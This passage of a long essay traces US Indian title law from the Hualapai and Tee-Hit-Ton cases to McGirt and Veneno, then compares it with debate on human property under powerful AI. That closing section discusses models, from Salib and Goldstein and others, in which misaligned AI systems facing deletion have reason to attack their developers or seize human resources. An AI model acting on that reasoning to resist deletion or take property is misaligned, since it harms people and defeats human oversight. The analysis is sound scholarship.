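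The Hualapais recovered only part of their country. In 1881 they told an army officer that white men had taken or fenced all the water, and asked for a reservation while some land was left. President Chester Arthur created it in 1883. Douglas treated their acceptance as a voluntary cession of everything outside the reservation (pp. 357–358), which secured the railroad's title there. "Voluntary" is a generous description, since the Hualapais could no longer reach the springs and so were asking for dry land that nobody else wanted.

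The railroad had surrendered its claims inside the reservation to the United States earlier in 1941, and the Court let the government seek back rents for any land there that the Hualapais could prove they had always occupied. Courts would therefore now enforce a right of occupancy against a private owner, even without a treaty. In the same opinion, however, Douglas wrote that Congress's power to extinguish the right was "supreme", and that no court could inquire into the justice of extinguishing it, whether Congress acted by treaty, "by the sword", by purchase or otherwise (p. 347). Nobody in the case had asked whether Congress must pay compensation when it extinguished the right.

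### The Tillamooks and Cohen's account of the purchases

In 1855 the Tillamooks and several neighbouring nations on the Oregon coast signed treaties ceding their land, but the Senate never ratified the treaties, and the government took the land without paying. Congress let the nations sue in 1935. In *United States v. Alcea Band of Tillamooks* (1946), the government argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that it could take Indian title without liability if it had never officially recognized that title.

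The United States lost, but no majority agreed on why. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for four justices, said that Congress's power over Indian affairs might be plenary "but it is not absolute", and that the power to extinguish title did not imply a power to do so without compensation. Hugo Black supplied the fifth vote on the narrower ground that the 1935 act had created the obligation to pay. Stanley Reed and two other justices dissented.

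The choice between these grounds determined whether the United States owed $14 million in interest. The Court of Claims valued the land at $3 million. If the United States had taken property under the Fifth Amendment, it also owed interest from the date of the taking, and ninety-five years of simple interest at about 5 percent came to nearly five times the principal. In 1951 the Supreme Court unanimously struck out the interest, explaining that none of the 1946 opinions had rested on the Fifth Amendment, although the four justices' language had suggested that theirs did.

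Between the two decisions, Cohen (1947), in *Original Indian Title*, supplied a history to support the Tillamooks' claim. He argued that when the United States bought its territory from France, Spain, Mexico and Russia, as every American schoolboy learned, it acquired mainly the power to govern. Napoleon could not sell farms and forests he did not own, and after paying him $15 million for Louisiana, the United States paid the Native nations there more than twenty times as much for the land. In all, Cohen estimated, it bought over two million square miles from Native nations for about $800 million, or some 60 cents an acre.

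If the government had nearly always bought Native land, then its exclusive power to extinguish the right of occupancy was in practice a power to buy, and seizing land without payment would depart from the usual practice. Cohen's argument is close to the "limited owner" view that Watson describes and Blumm defends.

Cohen was an advocate as well as a scholar. He had helped draft the 1946 law that set up the Indian Claims Commission to hear old grievances, and he counted as purchases many treaties that federal negotiators had obtained by bribes and threats. His total also covers a century and a half, and early prices were far below the average it implies. But he needed to show only that the United States had generally paid something and had treated payment as the way to get title, and the record strongly supports him on that point.

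### The Tee-Hit-Ton timber

The Tee-Hit-Tons are a clan of the Tlingits, a people of the islands and coast of south-eastern Alaska. In the early 1950s they numbered about 65. They claimed more than 350,000 acres of land and 150 square miles of water near Wrangell, in and around the Tongass National Forest. Presidents had created the forest by proclamation in the first decade of the century. In 1947 Congress authorized the Secretary of Agriculture to sell timber from the forest "notwithstanding any claim of possessory rights". The proceeds were to stay in a special account until ownership was settled. In August 1951 the Department of Agriculture contracted to sell a private company all the merchantable timber in the clan's territory.

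The clan sued under the Fifth Amendment. No treaty confirmed the Tee-Hit-Tons' title and no special statute required the government to pay, so the case raised the issue that earlier cases had avoided. The Court of Claims found that the clan had held original Indian title before the United States bought Alaska in 1867, but ruled that this was not enough to support the claim. The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed in *Tee-Hit-Ton Indians v. United States* in February 1955, by five votes to three. There were only eight justices because Robert Jackson had died the previous October and his successor had not yet joined the Court.

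Reed, who wrote the opinion, dealt first with recognition. The clan relied mainly on an 1884 act for the government of Alaska, under which Indians "shall not be disturbed" in possession of land they used, occupied or claimed. Reed thought Congress had merely kept things as they were until it could decide. To recognize title, Congress had to show a "definite intention" to grant legal rights and not just permission to stay (pp. 278–279).

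Reed then described what the clan had without recognition. After conquest, he wrote, the tribes were "permitted to occupy" parts of their former territory. They had a right of occupancy, "not a property right". The government protected that right against third parties but could itself end it without any enforceable obligation to pay (p. 279). The Interior Department, whose job included protecting Native interests, had put it more bluntly the year before in a letter Reed quoted, calling such rights "subject to the whim of the sovereign owner" (p. 289).

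Reed relied chiefly on *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, from which he said the Court had derived the rule against compensation. Marshall had stated no such rule, and his comparison of Native title to a lease supports compensation. In 1945 the Court had held that the government must pay a tenant when it takes over the tenant's lease, and Reed cited that decision in a footnote.

Reed also relied on *Beecher v. Wetherby* (1877), a dispute over logs cut in Wisconsin on land that Native people had occupied. The Court had declined to judge whether the government treated them justly because the point was not open "in a controversy between third parties" who did not derive title from the Indians. Reed quoted that passage (p. 281) against a Native clan that was suing on its own behalf. *Martin v. Waddell*, which he cited in support of conquest, fitted no better, because on the page he cited Taney had written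 that England claimed America by discovery and not by conquest.

Reed was right that no earlier decision had squarely required Congress to pay for unrecognized title. But none had squarely excused it from paying either, and his own view had been in dissent in 1946.

Reed's policy argument concerned money. In the second Tillamook case, the government had told the Court that pending claims, with interest, came to $9 billion (p. 283), roughly a fifth of all federal spending in 1951. The figure was a litigant's estimate, and most of it was presumably interest on nineteenth-century takings. Reed concluded that Congress should make "contributions" for Indian lands, as gifts, instead of owing their value with interest (p. 290). The Tee-Hit-Tons' claim would have added little, since the government had sold their timber less than four years before. But if the Court had awarded them compensation under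 the Constitution, it could hardly have refused interest to everyone else whose claim Congress had already allowed into court, so to protect the Treasury it had to hold that occupancy was not property.

### Conquest in Alaska

Near the end of the opinion, Reed wrote that "every American schoolboy knows" the tribes had lost their ancestral ranges by force, and that even when they ceded millions of acres for blankets and trinkets, "it was not a sale" but the conquerors' will that took the land (pp. 289–290). Cohen, who had died in 1953, had also invoked the schoolboy, but to make nearly the opposite point. Whether or not Reed was answering him, there is some truth in both versions. Reed took the threats behind many treaties as a reason why the government owed nothing even where it had made no treaty, though a court might instead have taken them as a reason to look harder at what the sellers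 received.

This history fit Alaska poorly. Tlingits destroyed a Russian post near Sitka in 1802. The Russians returned with a warship in 1804 and took the site after a battle, but they never controlled Tlingit country beyond a few posts. At Wrangell, according to testimony that Reed summarized, a Tlingit chief gave the Russians permission to build a house on the shore (p. 286). In 1867 Russia sold its claim to all of Alaska for $7.2 million, and Tlingit leaders objected that Russia had sold their land.

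The United States fought no war to acquire Tlingit land, but it did use force. The Army shelled the Tlingit village at Wrangell in December 1869, and the Navy destroyed much of Angoon in 1882, both in reprisal during disputes with the inhabitants. The attacks showed that the United States was stronger, which may explain why nobody took up arms against the canneries and the forest rangers. But neither attack ended in a surrender of territory, and Congress never bought the land or declared it forfeited. Calling this conquest would extend the term to any country where the government could have won a war.

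Reed answered that Russia had taken whatever it wanted, and that the Tlingits' way of life put them under the general rule anyway. He agreed with the Court of Claims that they were in "a hunting and fishing stage of civilization", and that their claims were closer to sovereignty than to ownership (p. 287). The evidence he described included winter villages, territories with known boundaries, and totem poles carved with claims to hunting and fishing grounds. Any clan member could use a piece of the land and keep others off while using it. This resembles the Cherokee constitution's rule for improvements more than wandering.

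Farming probably would not have helped them. In a footnote Reed observed that even the Pueblos of New Mexico, who had farmed in settled towns for centuries, had needed Congress to confirm their titles (p. 288). He also had to distinguish a 1909 decision in favour of Mateo Cariño, an Igorot farmer in the Philippines whose family had held its pasture by custom, without paper title. The distinction made Native ownership depend on the newcomers' purpose. The Court had explained in 1909 that the United States took the Philippines to administer them for their inhabitants, whereas the dominant purpose of white people in America had been "to occupy the land" (p. 284).

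Douglas dissented, joined by Chief Justice Earl Warren and Felix Frankfurter, arguing that Congress had recognized this title in 1884. He did not challenge Reed's account of conquest or the rule that unrecognized title carried no right to compensation. The 1884 bill had at first protected only land in the Indians' actual use. Senator Preston Plumb joked that this might leave each of them about two feet by six, the size of a grave, and got the Senate to add land "now claimed by them". Benjamin Harrison, who managed the bill, said he meant to save their rights "from all possible invasion" (p. 293). The act left the terms for acquiring "title" to later legislation, but Douglas took "title" there to mean formal papers, which miners did not yet have either.

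Douglas had the better reading of the debate. A promise not to disturb people in possession is hard to reconcile with selling the forest around them, and Reed's "definite intention" test required more than a Congress that knew almost nothing about Alaska was likely to have written down. Still, Douglas would only have sent the case back to determine whether the clan's rights included timber. None of the eight justices disputed that the Tee-Hit-Tons were not entitled to compensation without some act of Congress.

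### One acre in 1955

Suppose an acre of forest has $100 worth of timber and the United States wants it. The table shows the legal position after *Tee-Hit-Ton* under four kinds of possession.

| How the occupant holds the acre | Who can sell it | Who can sue | Who is paid if the United States takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settler's fee | The settler, to anyone | The settler, against intruders, and against the United States for payment | The settler, at full value |
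| Recognized title | The nation, with federal approval; or Congress, over the nation's objection | The nation, or the United States for it, against intruders; the nation, against the United States for payment | The nation, at full value |
| Unrecognized occupancy | The nation can cede its right to the United States, which can meanwhile sell the fee to others | The nation, or the United States for it, against intruders and buyers of the fee | Nobody, unless Congress chooses to pay |
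| Trespass | The true owner, but not the trespasser | The true owner, against the trespasser | The true owner |

The settler and the Shoshones get $100, but the Tee-Hit-Tons get nothing, although their families may have used the acre for centuries before the settler's family arrived. Under *Lone Wolf*, Congress could still sell land held under recognized title without the tribe's consent, and the courts would presume that the price was fair.

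The Tee-Hit-Tons were much better off than a trespasser if a logging company entered their land without permission. A court would protect their possession, at least if the United States was willing to sue or the court would hear the Tee-Hit-Tons themselves. An official could not evict them on his own authority, as the Hualapai case had established, and Congress had to make plain that it intended to end their right of occupancy. Once Congress had done so, they had no more right to payment from the United States than a trespasser did.

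Congress could still choose to pay. A 1935 statute had let the Tlingits and the neighbouring Haidas bring a joint claim for the loss of their lands. In 1968 the Court of Claims awarded them about $7.5 million, without interest, for most of south-eastern Alaska.

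## Indian title and tribal sovereignty in court since 1970

In December 1971 Congress paid for land that, under *Tee-Hit-Ton*, it could have taken without compensation. The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act ended aboriginal title throughout Alaska. In return, corporations owned by Alaska Natives received 44 million acres and $962.5 million, or roughly $3 for each acre Alaska Natives gave up. Oil companies had found an enormous field on the Arctic coast in 1968 and wanted a pipeline across land that Native villages claimed. Alaska Natives could delay the pipeline because the Interior Secretary, under pressure from them, had already stopped transferring federal land in the state until Congress dealt with their claims.

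Nations elsewhere mostly went to court, with very mixed results.

### The Oneidas' rent

The Oneidas fought on the American side in the Revolution, and the United States promised in three treaties to leave them secure in their land. The last, signed at Canandaigua in November 1794, described their New York reservation as "their property" until they chose to sell it to the people of the United States, "who have the right to purchase". Under that wording, the Oneidas owned their land subject only to a right of pre-emption. The next summer New York bought nearly all of it. Timothy Pickering, the Secretary of War, had warned the governor that federal law required a federal commissioner at any such purchase, but none attended.

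In 1970 the Oneidas sued two counties for two years' rent on the parts of that land the counties were using, deliberately keeping the test case small. The lower courts dismissed it as a matter of state law, but the Supreme Court unanimously sent it back for trial in *Oneida Indian Nation v. County of Oneida* (1974). The justices held that Indian title is a federal matter and that nobody can extinguish it without federal consent.

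The trial court awarded $16,694 plus interest. In 1985 the Supreme Court upheld the counties' liability by five votes to four. Justice Lewis Powell, who wrote the opinion, accepted that discovery had given the discovering nations fee title (p. 234), but he held that the Oneidas could sue to enforce their right of occupancy without a statute authorizing the suit. New York argued that two later treaties, which mentioned "the last purchase" and land "heretofore ceded", had approved the 1795 sale. Powell applied the rule from the Hualapai case that Congress must show a plain intention to extinguish Indian title, and he found that these passing references did not show one.

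Powell admitted that one would have expected claims so old to be "barred long ago" (p. 253), but he found no time limit that applied. Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, would have applied laches, the rule that a court may refuse to help someone who has waited unreasonably long to sue. Powell left that question open because the counties had not raised it on appeal. The Court also held that the counties could not use the federal courts to make New York reimburse them, because the Eleventh Amendment protected the state. The counties therefore bore all the liability for a purchase the state had made before either county existed.

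Powell called on Congress to settle the eastern claims. Congress had settled the Maine claims in 1980, when nations claiming nearly two-thirds of the state accepted $81.5 million. The parties in New York negotiated for years without agreeing.

### The Black Hills award

The 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie reserved western South Dakota, including the Black Hills, for the Sioux, and required three-fourths of the adult men to sign any cession. An army expedition found gold in the hills in 1874. Two years later Congress made further rations conditional on the Sioux giving up the hills. Federal commissioners collected signatures from about a tenth of the men, but Congress took the land in February 1877.

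The Sioux first sued in 1923, under a special statute, and lost. They could sue again only because Congress passed an act in 1978 that let the courts disregard that defeat. The government relied on *Lone Wolf* (1903), arguing that Congress had acted as a guardian, exchanging the Sioux's land for rations. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld a test that asks whether Congress made a good-faith effort to give the owners the full value of their land. If it did, it was managing their property and owes nothing more; otherwise, it took the property and must pay under the Fifth Amendment. Justice Blackmun, writing for the majority in *United States v. Sioux Nation* (1980), refused to presume good faith as the Court had in *Lone Wolf*, because Congress had promised rations without any real attempt to match them to the value of the Black Hills.

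Most of the money depended on that ruling. The Court of Claims based its judgment in *Sioux Nation of Indians* (1979) on an 1877 value of $17.1 million for the hills, with interest at 5 percent a year. The interest came to about $855,000 a year, or some $88 million over 103 years, which brought the award to about $105 million. The Tillamooks, whose title no treaty had confirmed, had received no interest.

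The Sioux nations refused the money because they want the Black Hills back and believe that accepting it would mean agreeing to sell them. The award has stayed in a federal account, earning more interest. Plains Humanities' *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* puts the total above $600 million by the late 1990s, and it has since passed $1 billion. When the Oglala Sioux sued for the land itself, a federal appeals court ruled in 1981 that Congress had provided only money for such claims. The Sioux were therefore entitled to payment under the Fifth Amendment but could not use it to refuse the sale.

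### *City of Sherrill* and the passage of time

In 1997 and 1998 the New York Oneidas, who by then had income from a casino, bought several parcels in the city of Sherrill. The land lay inside their old reservation, and the nation had last held it in 1805. The Oneidas argued that they had never lawfully lost their right of occupancy. Because they now owned the fee as well, they said, they held full title and could govern the land as they had before, without paying city property tax.

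The Supreme Court rejected the Oneidas' claim that their land was immune from tax in *City of Sherrill v. Oneida Indian Nation* (2005), by eight votes to one. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg cited the discovery rule in her first footnote as the source of the government's fee title, but she based her decision on the passage of time. New York had governed the area for two centuries, nearly all its residents were non-Indian, and they had "justifiable expectations" that this would continue. She would not let the Oneidas rekindle "embers of sovereignty that long ago grew cold". Justice John Paul Stevens, who had thought the suit in the 1985 case came far too late, dissented because he thought only Congress could end the land's immunity from tax.

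Ginsburg's argument closely resembles Marshall's appeal in 1823 to the property of "the great mass of the community", since both treat widespread reliance on an arrangement as a reason to keep it, however it began. But Marshall was protecting people who might otherwise have lost their farms. In Sherrill, no one risked losing land, because the Oneidas had bought it from willing sellers, though the city risked losing tax revenue and authority. New York's reliance was also harder to excuse than that of Marshall's landowners, because the state had bought Oneida land in defiance of a federal statute and a written warning.

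In other respects Ginsburg claimed less than Marshall had. He used settled expectations to help decide who owned the land, whereas she used them to deny one remedy, and she expressly left the 1985 ruling on damages undisturbed. She also worried, with some reason, that a town could hardly plan its roads or zoning if a nation could remove any parcel it bought from local control. She pointed to a statute that lets the Interior Department take land into trust for a nation after considering the effect on its neighbours. The Oneidas used it, and under a 2013 settlement with the state and counties they secured about 13,000 acres in trust.

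Three months after *Sherrill*, the Second Circuit Court of Appeals extended the ruling to claims for money damages in *Cayuga Indian Nation of New York v. Pataki*. The Cayugas had won $36.9 million, plus $211 million in interest, for land that New York bought in the same way. The court reversed the whole award, reasoning that a claim to possession comes too late even if the nation asks only for damages. In 2010 the same court dismissed the Oneidas' remaining claims, which the State of New York described as covering more than 250,000 acres.

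Laches normally requires the defendant to show that the plaintiff delayed without excuse. Newcomb (2018), in *Oneida Indian Nation v. County of Oneida*, quotes the court's statement that this defence "does not focus on the elements of traditional laches". The judges therefore did not have to ask why the Oneidas had waited, though much of the reason lay with the courts. Lower federal courts had no general power to hear claims under federal law until 1875, and the Oneidas' own suit failed on jurisdiction as late as 1972. It seems unfair to hold two centuries of delay against the Oneidas when the courts would not hear them for most of that time.

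### Proving occupancy at Banco Bonito

The Valles Caldera is a volcanic crater twelve miles across in the mountains of New Mexico. In 1860 Congress gave the Baca family the right to choose land in the territory, and they chose most of the crater. The land stayed in private hands until the United States bought it in 2000 for about $100 million to make a preserve. In 2012 Jemez Pueblo, a Native nation whose ancestors had farmed there, sued for the exclusive right to occupy all of it.

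Anyone with a claim against the United States from before August 1946 had to file it by 1951. The government argued that the Pueblo's claim arose in 1860 and had therefore expired. In 2015 the appeals court disagreed. The court reasoned that the Bacas had received fee title subject to any Native occupancy, as the railroad had in the Hualapai case, and that sheep grazing had not necessarily interfered with Jemez hunters and pilgrims. If it had not, the dispute with the government began only in 2000.

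The Pueblo then had to prove its title. Under the test restated in the Tenth Circuit's *Pueblo of Jemez v. United States of America* (2023), a nation must show "actual, exclusive, and continuous use and occupancy" of the land for a long time. Hunting, grazing and gathering plants all count as use. "Exclusive" means to the exclusion of other Native groups, so the Bacas' presence did not matter. Once established, title lasts until the United States clearly extinguishes it or the nation voluntarily abandons the land.

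After a 21-day trial, the judge found that Jemez people had used the whole crater for centuries, but so had the ancestors of many other pueblos and tribes. The claim to the entire preserve therefore failed. The Pueblo then asked for four smaller areas. It lost its claims to two of them for the same reason, and the appeals court held that it had raised its claim to a third, around a mountain shrine, too late.

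On Banco Bonito, in the south-west corner, by contrast, the Jemez had used a hundred fieldhouses, mostly between 1500 and 1650, and no other people had ever built any. The trial judge accepted that this gave them title by 1650. But they largely stopped farming there around then, and afterwards mainly crossed the area on trails to other parts of the crater. Other groups passed through too, and the judge thought the Jemez had lost their title because they could not have kept those groups out.

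The Tenth Circuit reversed by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Phillips posed a hypothetical in which one tribe has used land alone for two hundred years when another begins crossing it unseen, two years before the United States buys it. Under the government's argument, he wrote, the first tribe would lose its title to all the land unless it patrolled its borders and drove the intruders off by force. Judge Nancy Moritz, dissenting, argued that the majority had taken a "snapshot-in-time" view of title, which depends on use, and that nobody disputed 350 years of shared use.

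Phillips had to concede that an earlier decision, on Zuni land, supported the government. His view is still more convincing, because owners do not normally lose their land when neighbours walk across it. Moritz warned of similar claims to federal land nationwide. But most of those claims probably expired in 1951, and few tracts have a history as favourable to a claim as this one, where private owners left room for Native use and the federal government bought the land recently enough to allow a suit.

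The Pueblo received much less than the word "title" suggests. Under a settlement of October 2024, Banco Bonito, which covers about 3,035 of the preserve's 88,900 acres (Interior Department 2024), remains in the preserve and is managed by the National Park Service. Under the terms reported in Neary's *Feds Reach Settlement With Jemez Pueblo Over Rights to Valles Caldera Preserve*, Jemez people may hunt, gather plants and hold ceremonies there without federal permission, but may not sell what they take. They can ask the Park Service to close the area for a time, and the Park Service cannot build there without their approval. The public can visit except during these closures.

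The Pueblo had asked for exclusive possession, so this was a substantial compromise. Under *Tee-Hit-Ton*, Congress could still extinguish the title without paying, which may have made the Pueblo more willing to settle. Even so, Robert Coulter of the Indian Law Resource Center told KNAU (2023) that the ruling was a breakthrough, because it had not been clear that a nation could reclaim land to which its title had survived.

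### Oklahoma and the retreat from *Worcester*

Oklahoma convicted Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole, of sexual crimes against a child. He argued that the state had no right to try him because the crimes took place inside the boundaries that treaties of the 1830s and 1866 gave the Creek Nation. The Major Crimes Act, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Kagama*, leaves such cases to federal courts when the crimes occur on a reservation. Oklahoma answered that the reservation had ceased to exist when Congress divided it into private farms.

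In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled five to four for McGirt. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that only Congress can abolish a reservation and that it had never abolished the Creek reservation. Settlers had come to own most of the land, but ownership is separate from jurisdiction, a distinction Georgia's judges had overlooked in Corn Tassel's case. No homeowner in Tulsa lost title. State courts soon applied the ruling to the Cherokees, Choctaws, Chickasaws and Seminoles, so most of eastern Oklahoma is now recognized as reservation land.

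Oklahoma had also appealed to a century of settled practice. Gorsuch replied that unlawful acts, "performed long enough and with sufficient vigor, are never enough to amend the law". Marshall had written nearly the opposite in 1823, and Gorsuch's position is hard to reconcile with *Sherrill*, which Ginsburg wrote and the *McGirt* majority, including her, left standing. Both decisions can stand together on narrow grounds, since McGirt was defending himself against a prosecution and the Oneidas were asking a court for help. Blumenthal's Yale Law Journal note *We Hold the Government to Its Word* argues that the same insistence on Congress's clear intention could revive claims to aboriginal title, with the Jemez litigation as a model.

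Ginsburg died two months later, and Amy Coney Barrett replaced her. In *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022) the Court ruled the other way, again by five to four. Victor Castro-Huerta, who was not Native, had severely neglected his Cherokee stepdaughter. The Court held that states, as well as the federal government, can prosecute non-Indians for crimes against Indians on reservations. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that Indian country is "part of a State, not separate from a State", and that the Court had abandoned *Worcester*'s contrary view later in the nineteenth century.

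Kavanaugh had some precedent for state jurisdiction, since states had tried crimes between non-Indians on reservations since the 1880s. But the victim in this case was Cherokee, and Gorsuch, in dissent, pointed to a 1953 statute that lets states acquire this kind of jurisdiction. Congress amended it in 1968 to require the nation's consent, which Oklahoma had never obtained. States would have had much less need for the statute if they already held this jurisdiction. Kavanaugh's strongest practical argument was that a second prosecutor gives Native victims more protection, but the Cherokee Nation had told the Court that it did not want state jurisdiction.

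### Congress's power and the government's duty

The Indian Child Welfare Act of 1978 gives preference to relatives, and then to other Native families, when a court places a Native child for adoption. Congress passed it after surveys found that agencies had taken a quarter or more of Native children from their homes. Texas and several adoptive parents argued that Congress had no power over such matters. In *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023) the Court upheld the act 7–2.

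Barrett, for the majority, called Congress's power over Indian affairs plenary but said that it must come "from the Constitution, not the atmosphere". She did not say exactly where its limits were. Updike Schulzke (2025), in *The Court's Blush*, reads the decision as upholding plenary power "but barely". Gorsuch concurred but argued that the Constitution lets Congress manage relations with Native nations, and protect them from the states, without giving it power over their internal affairs. In his view, the act was valid because it restrained state agencies. Justice Clarence Thomas would have struck down the act because he found no clause authorizing it, which is much the same reason he rejects plenary power.

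In *Arizona v. Navajo Nation* (2023), decided a week after *Brackeen*, the Court considered how much a nation can enforce of the duty of protection from which *Kagama* had derived federal power. The Navajo reservation lies along the Colorado River, yet roughly a third of its households have no running water. The Navajo Nation asked for an order requiring the United States to assess its water needs and plan how to meet them. The Court refused, five to four. Writing for the majority, Kavanaugh accepted that the 1868 treaty reserved water for the reservation along with the land. But he held that a court can enforce a trust duty only if a treaty, statute or regulation spells it out, and that this treaty did not oblige the government to take steps to secure the water.

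Gorsuch's dissent argued that the Navajos were asking only for an account of the water rights the government already held on their behalf. An ordinary trustee has to provide at least that. Kavanaugh had a fair point that courts are badly placed to plan a region's water supply, but the request for an accounting hardly required them to. After these two decisions, Congress can rely on its general relationship with Native nations to legislate for them, but a nation that wants the government to act must point to specific language requiring it to.

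### *Veneno* and the challenge to *Kagama*

In *Veneno v. United States*, Quentin Veneno, a federal criminal defendant, asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Kagama*. The Court declined to hear his case on 10 November 2025. Gorsuch (2025), joined by Thomas, dissented and called plenary power "a theory that should make this Court blush".

Because *Kagama* had set aside the Indian commerce clause, Gorsuch concentrated on its other grounds. He argued that the clause on federal territory covers land belonging to the United States and does not let Congress run the internal affairs of another government inside a state. He added that the discovery rule is not in the Constitution and that, under *Worcester*, it left Native nations their self-government. He dismissed the last ground, wardship, as colonial prejudice. In a footnote he quoted the British writer Richard Price, who asked in 1776 whether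 the people of Japan could become proprietors of Britain by sailing along its coast.

Gorsuch's argument is persuasive on the constitutional text, and no justice published an answer. Its consequences are less simple than he allowed. He wrote that Native nations could try serious crimes themselves or agree by treaty to federal help. But another federal statute caps most tribal sentences at one year per offence, or three years in courts that meet certain conditions. A nation would also need that cap lifted before it could punish a murder adequately. The cap might fall with *Kagama*, since it also regulates internal affairs, but that would be uncertain until a court ruled. His argument also leaves the land rules mostly unchanged. He accepted that discovery may have barred private purchases, and he did not mention *Tee-Hit-Ton*.

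The Court's refusal to hear the case left *Kagama* in force. Accepting a case takes four justices, and only two dissented from the refusal. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, notes that the Court rescheduled the case seventeen times and infers that Gorsuch spent about eight months looking for votes. The two dissenters may also want different things. Turtle Talk, a blog on Indian law, suggests that Thomas is hostile to tribal sovereignty as well as to congressional power. If Congress lost its power and the nations did not gain it, the states probably would. Brett (2025), in *Domination Chronicles*, warns against mistaking cracks in federal doctrine for liberation.

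### What the protections rest on

| Protection | Legal basis | Who can remove it | Native work behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suing over an unlawful sale | Judge-made federal law; the Trade and Intercourse Acts | Congress; courts, by finding the claim too late | The Oneidas' test case |
| Full payment with interest for treaty land | The Fifth Amendment, once a treaty or statute recognizes title | Nobody, short of amending the Constitution, though Congress must allow the suit | Nearly sixty years of Sioux litigation |
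| The Creek reservation | Treaties | Congress, in clear words | A Creek government that outlasted Congress's attempts to dissolve it |
| Preference for Native adoptive homes | The 1978 act | Congress; courts, if they find it discriminatory | Campaigns by Native families and nations |
| Jemez use of Banco Bonito | Aboriginal title and the 2024 settlement | Congress | Twelve years in court |

Congress has used its power over Native nations harshly within living memory. Under a policy called termination, it ended its relationship with more than a hundred nations and bands from 1953. The Menominees of Wisconsin lost federal recognition in 1961. Their reservation became a county too poor to pay for its own hospital, and their managers began selling lakefront lots to outsiders to raise money. No court would have restored the nation, because Congress had acted within its plenary power. Ada Deer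 and other Menominees lobbied Congress instead, and it reversed the termination in December 1973.

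## The debate over human property under AI

Native nations held their land under a much stronger government that could take it from them. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think people may one day be in a similar position, owning houses, land and shares in a world where AI systems do nearly all the work and could seize any of it. These writers disagree about whether such systems would have a reason to leave people's property alone, and some look for an answer in the history of conquest, including the American purchases and removals.

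### Hanson's retirees

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), argued that sharing a law with future robots matters more than sharing values with them. He expected robots to become vastly more capable than people and compared living among them to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly want a country whose people are law-abiding enough to respect their property. Hanson thought people could prosper for a long time if the robots used "the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they used with people.

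A commenter on the post objected that anyone who can build robots to value obeying the law can also give them other good values. That is fair if engineers have to build in the obedience, but Hanson was also making a claim about incentives, which he explained in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*. He argued that if some groups plan to "eat" another, the rest will wonder who is next, which makes the first attack much harder. A group with many ties to the rest of society is harder still to attack, because it will hear of the plan early and can retaliate or "suggest other groups to eat instead". As long as robots gained power gradually and within the law, he saw no more reason for them to exterminate people than for people to exterminate retirees.

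The comparison with retirees is imperfect, since workers tolerate pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves, and robots will never become human.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to Hanson, argues that at first glance an AI system gains by taking a person's property whenever V − C is greater than P, where V is what the property is worth to the system, C is the cost of stealing it, and P is the value of what the person would produce with it. For example, the system gains by seizing a farm that is worth 100 to it, costs 30 to seize and would yield 20 in its owner's hands. As AI improves, V increasingly exceeds P, and the owner's safety comes to depend on C. The reply describes an earlier expectation that law would protect people only from AI about as weak as themselves, but partly accepts Hanson's view. Henry Knox made a similar calculation about the Wabash country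 in 1789.

### Trade as a way out of war

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask instead what rights people should give AI systems. They consider systems of roughly human ability that are "misaligned", meaning they pursue goals people do not want. Under present law, such a system is the property of the company that developed it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent and a replacement's would overlap by 80 percent, the company will want to delete it, and the police and courts will take the company's side. The system therefore has a reason to disable the company and everyone who might help it.

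Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, in which only the order of the payoffs matters.

| | AI systems attack | AI systems leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| **People leave AI systems alone** | People 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side does not. So both attack and get 1,000 each, though each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. The rival land buyers Kades describes faced the same dilemma.

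Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be deleted would not reliably fix this, because people would lose whatever AI systems gained from it, and the systems would therefore expect people to go back on it. Contracts make both sides better off. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it, but courts could enforce small bargains, such as a vaccine design in exchange for computing time. An AI system would also need to own property, so that it could keep what it earned, and to sue for damage, so that people could not dictate terms by threatening to destroy it. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001, which is more than a successful attack would have brought, and both can go on trading.

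The model leaves out discounting, the preference for having things sooner. If each trade is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, and attacking is better again. Salib and Goldstein are therefore too optimistic when they write that discounting would generally just require more trades. Their figures are only illustrative, but the peace does depend on both sides being patient or on the trade being very valuable. Even with trade, a side that expects an attack should still attack first. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting rights would also signal that people mean to cooperate.

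They concede that all this fails if people have nothing to offer. Their main answer is comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300. An AI system that is short of computer chips might likewise pay people to look after its machines, even if it could do the work better itself. But if it is short of energy, it would do better to "let humans starve in the dark", because people use energy to stay alive.

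AI systems might also want to buy people's land and other resources, but Salib and Goldstein admit that this would protect people only until they had sold those resources. Something similar happened to many Native nations. The United States wanted their land much more than their labour, and a nation that had sold most of its land had little left to bargain with.

War also destroys what both sides want. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 40 percent from fighting. Any division that gives both sides more than that is better for them than war. But suppose the AI systems would win 95 times in 100 and the war would destroy only 5 percent. They could then expect about 90 percent from fighting, so they would accept peace only if it left people less than a tenth. The prospect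 of this destruction can prevent a war and still leave the weaker side with very little, as it did when federal negotiators bought land at two cents an acre.

### "He may be next"

In *The case for AI property rights* (last revised in January 2026), Guive Assadi tries to avoid relying on human labour at all. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells leading AI developers simulated environments for training their models. He has a professional interest in AI progress, but his proposal would not obviously suit the company's customers, since their models could demand wages.

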